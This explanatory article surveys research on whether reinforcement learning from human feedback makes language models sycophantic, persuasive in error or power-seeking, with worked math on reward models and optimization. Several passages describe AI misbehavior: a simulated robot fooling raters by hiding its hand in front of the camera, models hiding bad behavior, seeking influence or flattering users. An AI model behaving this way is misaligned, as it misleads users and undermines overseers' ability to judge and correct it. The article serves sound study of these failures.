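# Sycophancy, Power-Seeking and Convincing Falsehoods as Side Effects of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

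## How training on human feedback works, and what is said to go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers collect people's judgments of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgments, and adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. Researchers used early versions of the method to train simulated robots and programs that played video games. The method became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released at the end of 2022.

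Critics say that RLHF makes models agree with users even when the users are wrong, makes the models' false answers more convincing, and could lead models to seek power. All three criticisms depend on how RLHF uses a score to represent the quality of an answer.

### One question, from base model to trained policy

Suppose a user types "Is 2,047 a prime number?" The answer is no, since 2,047 is 23 times 89, but few people know that offhand.

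A language model starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. It may not answer a question even when it has the knowledge to do so. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that follows the question "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy.

Supervised fine-tuning changes this by continuing the same training in text prediction on prompts paired with good answers. The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired 40 contractors to write and judge answers, and used about 13,000 prompts for this first stage.

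The model will now answer the question about 2,047, though not always in the same way. It gives each possible answer a probability and draws from among them. Researchers call this rule the policy. Say that two draws produce these answers:

- "Yes. 2,047 is 2¹¹ − 1, and 11 is prime. The same pattern gives 3, 7, 31 and 127, which are all prime."
- "No, it is not prime."

A rater reads two responses and marks the better one. The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). The paper used comparisons instead of scores because people found them easier to give in some of its tasks. Its raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds per choice.

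Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the reward. The standard way to connect these numbers to people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt *x* and answers *A* and *B*,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

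where *r* is the reward. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means that a rater picks *A* about 73% of the time, and a lead of two points about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. If 60 raters in 100 prefer the "Yes" answer about 2,047, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.4 points in favor of the wrong answer.

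The formula allows for disagreement among raters, and the 2017 paper also assumed a 10% chance that a rater responds at random. Both allowances treat errors as noise, so neither helps when most raters prefer the same answer for a bad reason. A reward model that fits the data perfectly will reproduce that preference.

In the last stage the model answers new prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, and the reward model scores the answers without a person reading them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is to find the policy π that maximizes

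$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\right)$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score of the answers *y* that the policy gives. The second is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The drift is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each answer's new probability and its old one. An answer that has become ten times as likely counts as about 2.3 in this average, and the divergence is zero if the policy has not changed.

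The number β sets the optimization pressure. A larger β makes drift cheaper, so training pushes harder toward high reward. (Lambert puts the coefficient directly in front of the KL term and calls that β, so in his formula a larger value means more restraint.)

The penalty is there because the reward model can misjudge answers, especially ones unlike those it was trained on. Most of the comparisons for InstructGPT involved answers from models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. When training moves a model too far from its starting point, its answers can include repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters.

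Best-of-N sampling applies the same kind of pressure without changing the model. The developer draws N answers to a prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest. Suppose the "Yes" answer about 2,047 turns up in one draw out of ten and always scores highest. With N = 1 a user gets it 10% of the time, and with N = 16 about 81%. Researchers like the method because they can adjust the pressure by changing N. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, typically moves a model much further from its starting point than best-of-N does.

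None of this implies that RLHF makes models less truthful overall, and early results suggested the opposite. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These results compare the base model with the finished one, so they don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of supervised fine-tuning.

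### Three rewards and Goodhart's law

The word "reward" covers three different things in this process, which Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separate in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The true reward is what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer. The human reward is what a human evaluator approves, usually under time pressure. The training reward is the automatic score that the algorithm pushes up. Here is how they might come out for four answers to the question about 2,047:

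| Answer | True reward | Human reward | Training reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "No. 2,047 = 23 × 89." | High | High | High |
| "No, it is not prime." | High | Uncertain | Middling |
| "Yes," with the pattern 3, 7, 31, 127 | Low | High, if the rater is in a hurry | High |
| Gibberish that the reward model happens to overrate | Low | Low | High |

The gibberish scores well because the training reward differs from the human reward. The reward model has made a mistake that no rater would make, and anyone who reads the output can reject it. The polished "Yes" is more troublesome because the reward model has correctly predicted the rater's judgment, and that judgment is wrong, so more comparisons from the same hurried raters would only confirm the score.

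Both gaps can be small before training and widen during it. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Among the answers a model gives before RLHF, the ones raters like may well be mostly correct, so approval is a decent measure of correctness. But training favors whatever scores highest, and an answer can score high because it is correct or because it has some other quality that raters reward. The more strongly training optimizes for approval, the more answers of the second kind it can produce. Wen and colleagues apply the law to human reward, saying that people's approval becomes a less accurate evaluation once it is the target of optimization.

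Lambert describes the usual course of such a run as over-optimization, in which true quality first rises with the score, then falls while the score keeps climbing. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. An over-optimized model can also score well on new examples, as long as the same flawed reward model scores them.

An early case of the human gap involved a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work with Christiano, describes how the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the raters approved. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They also kept collecting new comparisons during training, and Christiano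 and colleagues report that this kept the system from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. New comparisons work when raters can see the errors in the reward model, but the raters judging the robot hand had missed the error too and needed a better view.

### Three separate claims

The first claim is that RLHF produces sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) uses the word to mean seeking human approval in unwanted ways, and mostly measures whether a model shifts its answers toward the user's stated views. For example, a sycophantic model would be more likely to wrongly call 2,047 prime if the user said they were fairly sure it was.

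The second claim is that RLHF makes a model better at convincing people of wrong answers, without anyone intending it. Wen and colleagues call this unintended sophistry. The "Yes" with its list of real primes is a small example.

The third claim concerns power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep resources, influence or freedom from shutdown because these help with many goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that models trained with pretraining and then RLHF could come to plan toward broad goals that their developers did not intend, and that power would be useful for reaching those goals. It is a position paper about future systems and presents this as a hypothesis.

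These claims are often made together, but none of them implies another. A model can be sycophantic without being convincing. "You're right, it's prime!" contains no argument, and a rater who does the division will see that it is false. Sycophancy need not involve a false statement of fact, as when a model praises a bad poem because the user wrote it. Sophistry does not require agreeing with the user, who may have no opinion about 2,047, or may correctly believe that it is composite and be talked out of it. A model that sought power could answer the question correctly every time, if good performance kept it in use.

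Neither sycophancy nor convincing falsehoods show that a model has aims beyond the conversation. Training may simply have made flattering or polished answers more likely.

Each claim needs its own evidence. To test for sycophancy, researchers can change the user's stated opinion and see whether the model's answer changes. To show sophistry, they must find that human evaluators judge the model's answers less accurately after it is trained. To study power-seeking, they need situations where a model could gain or protect influence, and a reason to think RLHF caused its behavior there. The claims may still share a cause, since raters who reward agreement may also reward confident error, but this needs to be tested.

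### Where the worry came from

RLHF was a response to worries about safety. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a hand-written reward function often leads to behavior that satisfies the function but not the person who wrote it, and they hoped that learning the reward from people would help. OpenAI acknowledged in a post at the time that the method could be only as good as the evaluator's sense of what looks correct.

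Two years later, Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) described a broader version of the problem. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods. It can find ways to persuade someone, but helping that person work out what is true is much harder to score. Christiano expected machine learning to widen this difference across companies, governments and the law, as systems got better at whatever people could measure. The contrast between persuading and informing, which he credits to Wei Dai, is close to the later claim about convincing falsehoods.

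The post treats influence-seeking as a second problem. A system that wanted influence would do well in training, because doing well is a good way to get influence, so training would not remove it. Christiano did not know how often such systems would arise. He found it reassuring that training changes a policy gradually, so that one with roughly the right behavior might become established before influence-seeking became sophisticated enough to work. He wrote that the concern did not depend on a detailed account of modern machine learning. It would apply to many kinds of training, which makes it hard to attribute to RLHF in particular.

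Ajeya Cotra introduced the term "sycophant" to the discussion in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021). She asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The candidates include "saints", who want to help; "sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term; and "schemers", who want the company for their own ends. All three types can do well in an interview designed by the child.

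The child stands for people who train a model more capable than themselves. Because they are fallible, they will sometimes approve of bad behavior that looks good, and training will reinforce it. One of Cotra's examples is a financial adviser model that puts its customers' money into Ponzi schemes because the returns look excellent. People might discover the problem later and give the behavior a low rating, but Cotra points out that this could teach the model either to behave well or to hide its bad behavior, and it might be hard to tell which.

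Cotra also gives the optimists' reply that a model rewarded for honesty where people can check its answers may also be honest where they can't, because "answer all questions honestly" could be the easiest rule to learn. Much of the later evidence on sycophancy and sophistry bears on this disagreement.

The meaning of "sycophancy" has since shifted. Cotra's sycophant single-mindedly pursues approval, while later experiments measure only behavior. A high score on a sycophancy test shows that a model shifts its answers toward its users' views, but not whether it is pursuing a goal. When Sharma and colleagues took up the idea in 2023, they considered it still unclear whether flaws in human preferences were driving the behavior.

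### What "RLHF" covers now

In 2022 the three stages described above were more or less the whole process. Lambert's book, which follows the field into 2026, treats RLHF as one part of post-training, meaning everything done to a model after its large-scale training on text. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization.

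The judgments often come from other models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares two answers using a written list of principles, and its choices replace some human judgments. Cost is a large part of the appeal. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and an AI judgment less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data has little noise but more bias. The case against RLHF depends on the bias that human data still has, and Lambert lists sycophancy among the faults that raters can pass on.

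For mathematics and code, developers increasingly use automatic checks, such as whether the final answer matches the reference answer or the program passes its tests. A checker supplied with the factors of 2,047 gives the polished "Yes" no reward. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 first on about a million supervised fine-tuning examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. For open-ended tasks, a language model may grade each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt.

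This mixture makes it harder to attribute a finished model's behavior to RLHF. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic in April 2025, the question was which of several reward signals had caused it. Replacing the human rater with a rubric or a set of tests does not remove the underlying difficulty, because those rewards can also diverge from the true reward. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, attributes misbehavior in recent models mainly to how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. It presents this as an expectation and leaves open how much of the problem would remain if the grading were perfect.

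## What human raters prefer: agreement, confidence and polish

The raters' comparisons are the first place where a bias toward agreement or confidence could enter training. Several large sets of comparisons are public, so researchers can look for this bias without training a language model.

### A regression on 15,000 comparisons

Sharma and colleagues analyzed the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Crowd-workers had chosen the more helpful of two answers, judging as if they had written the request themselves. The researchers randomly sampled 15,000 pairs and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as whether one was more truthful, polite or authoritative than the other. Each feature counts as +1 if answer *A* has more of it, −1 if answer *B* does, and 0 if they are equal.

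A Bayesian logistic regression then estimated a weight for each feature, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the weighted sum of the features in place of the difference in reward. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

When one answer had more of a single feature and the two were otherwise equal, the difference changed the chance that raters preferred it by at most about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest features. It stayed near the top when the researchers left out a sixth of the data or dropped other features, though authoritativeness ranked higher in some of these runs. Raters were also more likely to prefer truthful answers.

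The agreement label covers both good service and sycophancy, so the regression cannot separate the two. GPT-4 had to pick the answer that better matched the "preferences, biases, and beliefs" that the person stated or implied. A meatless recipe for a vegetarian counts as a match, and so does an answer that confirms a vegetarian's mistaken belief about protein.

Its weights also describe comparisons in which everything else is equal. That condition fails when a user is wrong about a fact, because the answer that agrees is less truthful. Suppose, for illustration, that matching the user's view and being truthful would each, on their own, raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 56%. If the user is right, the accurate answer has both advantages and raters prefer it about 62% of the time. If the user is wrong, one answer is truthful and the other matches the user's view, so raters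 split evenly.

Raters with these weights would reward truth less when the user needs correcting, though they would not prefer falsehood. In those cases, another quality, such as better evidence or a more confident tone, could decide which response they choose.

### When agreeing means being wrong

Sharma and colleagues tested what happens when agreement and truth conflict by writing prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment. About half of the misconceptions came from TruthfulQA and from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast about health fads. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. The team sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability that Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The claim that sound can travel through a vacuum is in the easiest group, and the claim that the sun is yellow when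 seen from space is in the hardest.

The test used three kinds of reply. A bare correction was a single sentence, such as "I don't think that's right." An explained correction was a paragraph on why the user was wrong, and a sycophantic reply was a paragraph arguing for the misconception. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored explained corrections above sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time.

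The 95% figure is weak evidence that the reward model values agreement itself. A one-line denial gives the user no explanation, so a reward model that valued only length and explanation could produce the same figure. The 45% comes from a fairer comparison, though the sycophantic replies still had an advantage. The researchers told a model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 versions of each sycophantic reply and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the explained corrections. The result therefore concerns unusually good deception, of the kind a capable sycophantic model might produce.

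Crowd-workers then compared the sycophantic replies with the explained corrections, with five workers judging each misconception. They usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. None of them was the user who held the misconception, and they were instructed not to look anything up.

A rater who chose wrongly in this setting was probably persuaded by a bad argument, since the rater had no opinion of their own for a response to flatter. The human result is therefore better evidence about convincing falsehoods than about a preference for agreement. Some of the hardest items are also debatable, such as the claim that learning music improves thinking, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a few of the claims they classed as misconceptions may be true.

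### Newer data on agreement

The 2023 regression did not record whether the user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) added that step in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study. Their language-model grader first labels a user's claim as, for example, valid, contested or invalid, then places each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers 92% of the time.

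They applied it to hh-rlhf and two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors vote between answers from two models. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers, which the researchers split into pairs. In the table, the gap is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

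| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
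| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that annotators generally prefer agreement and models learn to flatter from them. Part of this preference for agreement comes from cases where the user was right, so raters had good reason to choose the answer that agreed.

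The Chatbot Arena column fits that conclusion less well. Its gap for invalid moral and interpersonal claims is larger than its gap for valid factual ones, so on these topics voters did reward misplaced agreement. Stakes also had opposite effects in the two older datasets. From low to high stakes, the gap grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in hh-rlhf. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that whether raters reward agreement depends on who is judging and what instructions they are given. Unlike the regression, their gaps do not control for other qualities, so an agreeable answer may have won because it was also longer or clearer.

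*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), a paper about faults in reward models, still treats it as established that human annotators systematically reward sycophantic answers. The Meta figures support only the weaker statement that some groups of raters reward such answers on some kinds of claim.

Raters can also prefer a warm tone without preferring answers that accept the user's premise. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing.

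Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested flattery more directly. They had a model write two answers to questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy. The answers differed mainly in how much they agreed with the user. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, as they would if they had no preference. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. For this kind of flattery, replacing human raters with model judges would make the problem worse.

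However, training on preference data can pass on sycophantic agreement even when the chosen answers agree with the user about as often as the rejected ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this could happen with Dolci-Instruct-DPO, an open dataset for direct preference optimization in which 5.93% of the chosen answers and 6.41% of the rejected ones agreed with the user. The paper suggests that the signal may be spread thinly over many examples that don't look sycophantic.

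People seem to prefer sycophancy when the answers are about themselves. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. Of these, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They often said that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

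Raters' preference for agreement seems to have a limit. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) had people rate answers to personal and workplace conflicts. Ratings rose from critical answers to neutral or affirmative ones, then fell for sycophantic ones. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an ordinary assistant had the highest average satisfaction and trust, ahead of two sycophantic versions, and people were least satisfied with a version designed to be objective. These results may mean that people dislike coldness more than they like flattery.

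### Confidence as a substitute for checking

Raters can also reward a wrong answer when the user has expressed no opinion. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowd-workers to mark ten kinds of error in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by models. A different group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of the source material did.

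One likely reason is that factual errors, such as a false date in a fluent summary, take work to find, while anyone can see that a model has refused to answer. The workers agreed with each other more about refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about factual errors (0.64).

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the tone by giving the models hidden instructions to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. They carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how many errors the workers missed. The workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the answer was assertive.

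The workers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written in the normal tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false. The workers apparently took hesitation as a sign of error.

Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between perceived assertiveness and overall quality. They note that this does not establish which causes which, since good answers may sound more assured. They also compared Llama 2 13B Chat, which was trained with RLHF, with Cohere models that were not. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive. The models differed in many other ways, so the researchers call this preliminary evidence about RLHF.

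One weakness of the experiments is that the researchers who designed the study also supplied the expert judgments. Another is that the models date from 2023. But even raters who care about truth could produce the finding about tone if they use confidence as a clue when checking is difficult, as a hurried rater might with the "Yes" about 2,047 and its list of real primes.

### Length and other signs of polish

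Length works in a similar way, because a longer answer often does contain more. *Reward Bias Substitution* collects earlier studies of this bias. In large public votes, length was the most influential feature of style, and controlling for it substantially changed the ranking of models. However, two methods that weakened the link between length and reward also made the reward model worse at predicting people's preferences, and more than doubled its failures on prompts for which people wanted the longer answer.

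Voters don't always prefer longer answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) starts with about 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes and builds a test for reward models from cases where people preferred a shorter or more plainly formatted answer. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar public voting site run by the French government, warns that some visitors may not read both answers and may go by length, tone or formatting, but it does not measure how often this happens.

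Bharadwaj and colleagues also used their paired answers to separate polish from content, varying length, list formatting, jargon and vagueness. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference data. Across these four features and sycophancy, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with being preferred by people (−0.12) and positively with being preferred by a reward model (+0.36).

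Reward models may pick up some biases from patterns in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. Jargon may well accompany expertise in ordinary answers, so a preference for expert answers would look like a preference for jargon. A reward model can then learn to reward jargon itself, even when someone has added it to an answer for no reason. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models' preferences differed from the human majority's in more than half of the pairs, so it would be a mistake to blame the raters' taste.

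The reward models' preference for lists, however, was close to that of the human judges, so more comparisons from similar people would be unlikely to remove it.

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two open reward models from OpenAssistant to see what human comparisons add to a model that has already learned from other data. The later model had also trained on the human comparisons in hh-rlhf. Other things equal, an eloquent text scored 1.40 points higher than a plain one under the earlier model and 0.81 points higher under the later one. This is a single pair of small models, but the result goes against the idea that human feedback always increases the reward for polish.

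In 26% of pairs, the later model still scored the answer people had rejected above the one they had chosen. Some of these are not clear mistakes by the reward model, because GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers used to label the texts, often disagreed with the human choice in the same pairs. GPT-4 Turbo also could not separate the two answers in 73% of all pairs, so many of the human choices may be close to random.

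Some reward models also respond to the style of particular language models, which has nothing to do with whether an answer is correct. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how much rewards vary with an answer's resemblance to a given model's typical writing. This resemblance was associated with only about 1% of the variation in how answers ranked, averaged over the cases studied, and with 4% to 16% for individual models.

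### Errors that raters share

People do not always agree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of answers again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. If people have a settled preference and depart from it at random, a 20% error rate on each judgment would produce about this figure. The sample is small, and the answers concerned how an assistant should use what it remembers about a person, which may be unusually hard to judge.

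Random errors like these tend to cancel out as the number of comparisons grows, but errors in the same direction do not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that working conditions could cause such errors. For instance, raters who spend long shifts reading about abuse or self-harm might come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This preference would reflect the rater's state during the work, whether or not the answer endorsed the user's beliefs.

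Suppose a fraction *f* of the judgments come from raters in such a state, and that the state raises the probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ. The average probability then becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where *p*₀ is the probability without the shift. With *f* = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, and a reward model that fits the data exactly gives the comforting answer a lead of about 0.12 points. Collecting ten times as many judgments under the same conditions leaves the 3-point shift where it was.

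This would happen even if the raters' errors were independent of each other. If raters in the same office also tend to be in the same state at the same time, their judgments provide less information than the same number of independent judgments would. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with a standard formula from survey statistics. In groups of *n* raters whose judgments have a correlation of ρ within the group, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. For 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is about 48. The correlation makes the average shift harder to estimate but does not make it larger.

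The usual quality checks could miss the problem. Developers often look for raters who disagree with their colleagues, but if most of a team has shifted in the same direction, a rater who hasn't shifted will look unreliable. Testing the reward model on fresh comparisons from the same team does not help either, because those comparisons contain the same shift.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a method for testing them, but no data on whether this happens. Their values for *f*, δ and ρ are illustrative, and the public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, with little from people who compare answers for RLHF. The most direct prediction is that raters will prefer validating answers more strongly as they see more distressing material. Testing this prediction requires records of individual raters over time,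 which companies do not publish.

The pilot study they propose would instead compare versions of Tülu 3 from after each of its three training stages. Each version would answer 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral. The pilot could show whether their measures detect a distinctive style of emotional validation, but it could not trace that style to the raters' working conditions. GPT-4o rated the new comparisons in Tülu 3's preference training, so any such style might have come from another model.

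## How reward learning and optimization amplify a rater bias

If raters slightly favor answers that agree with the user, the trained model can agree far more often than the raters would choose. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for prompts where the user holds a false belief. They first analyze the last stage of training, taking the reward as given, and then ask which patterns in the raters' comparisons would produce a reward that favors agreement.

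### Reweighting the starting policy

The objective in the last stage, expected reward minus a penalty for drift, has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Here π₀ is the starting policy and β is the optimization pressure. The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by the weight *e*^(βr), then divides by *Z*, the average weight, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, note that for any policy π the objective equals

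$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta\right)$$

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_β, so every other policy does worse.

Now let *g* be 1 for answers that agree with the user's false belief and 0 for answers that correct it. The change in how often the model agrees is

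$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(g,\; e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

Agreement grows exactly when the covariance is positive, which happens when agreeing answers carry larger weights, on average, than corrections. The same theorem holds for any other behavior, regardless of why that behavior is associated with high reward.

Suppose a user believes that 2,047 is prime, the starting policy agrees in 30% of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points higher than every correction. At β = 2, an agreeing answer gets *e* (about 2.72) times the weight of a correction. Out of 100 answers, the 30 that agree now have a total weight of about 82, compared with 70 for the corrections, so the optimized policy agrees about 54% of the time.

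Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 points means that raters choose the agreeing answer in about 62% of comparisons. With that preference held fixed, the model's behavior depends on the pressure:

| Optimization pressure β | How often the model agrees |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (no training) | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 2 | 54% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 8 | 96% |

Only the product of β and the gap matters. A developer who halves the gap but doubles the pressure gets the same model.

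The starting policy also matters, because the weights can only raise or lower the probabilities the model already assigns. If the model had agreed 1% of the time, the same gap at β = 2 would have raised that to 2.7%. A model that is confident in its own answer whatever the user says therefore has little agreement to amplify.

Some of that agreement is present before any training as an assistant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Every base model shifted toward an answer that someone in the prompt said was right, and shifted more when that person was a professor than when the source was unreliable. When a user objected after the model had answered, base models mostly kept their answers, but every later version changed its answer more often. Some of those later versions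 had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, so reward training was not the only source of the behavior.

### Weak and strong pressure

When β is small, the weight *e*^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula becomes much simpler. If *p* is the starting rate of agreement,

$$\text{change in agreement} \approx \beta\, p\,(1-p)\,\left(\bar{r}_{\text{agree}} - \bar{r}_{\text{correct}}\right)$$

The direction now depends only on whether the model's agreeing answers have a higher average reward than its corrections. For the prime-number example at β = 0.2, the approximation and the exact formula both give a rise of 2.1 percentage points.

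Under stronger optimization, the average score can be misleading because the exponential puts most of the weight on the highest-scoring answers. Suppose that corrections always score 1, while one in ten agreeing answers scores 3 and the other nine score 0. The agreeing answers average only 0.3, and at β = 0.5 training lowers agreement from 30% to 26%. At β = 2 it raises agreement to 71%, and nearly all of that comes from the high-scoring tenth, which could be the answers that make an unusually good case for a false claim. A developer who checked the model early in training would see sycophancy fall before it rose.

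The reversal can also go the other way. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which agreeing answers have the higher average reward, but stronger optimization favors corrections because a few of them score very highly.

### Best-of-N

Best-of-N sampling also reweights the starting policy, but the weight depends on an answer's rank. Let *U* be the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Then

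$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{best-of-}N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

With N = 4, the top answer becomes four times as likely, while an answer in the middle of the ranking becomes half as likely. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers are overrepresented near the top of the ranking.

If agreement always scores higher than correction, as in the prime-number example, best-of-N returns a correction only when all N draws are corrections. For N = 4 the chance of that is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the user gets an agreeing answer 76% of the time. For N = 8 the chance of an agreeing answer is 94%. These figures would be the same with a lead of only 0.01 points, provided that every agreeing answer had it.

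### From the raters' choices to a reward gap

The next step is to find out when the raters' comparisons give agreement a higher average reward. The comparisons that matter are mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues summarize these in a mixed-pair bias statistic:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}\right]$$

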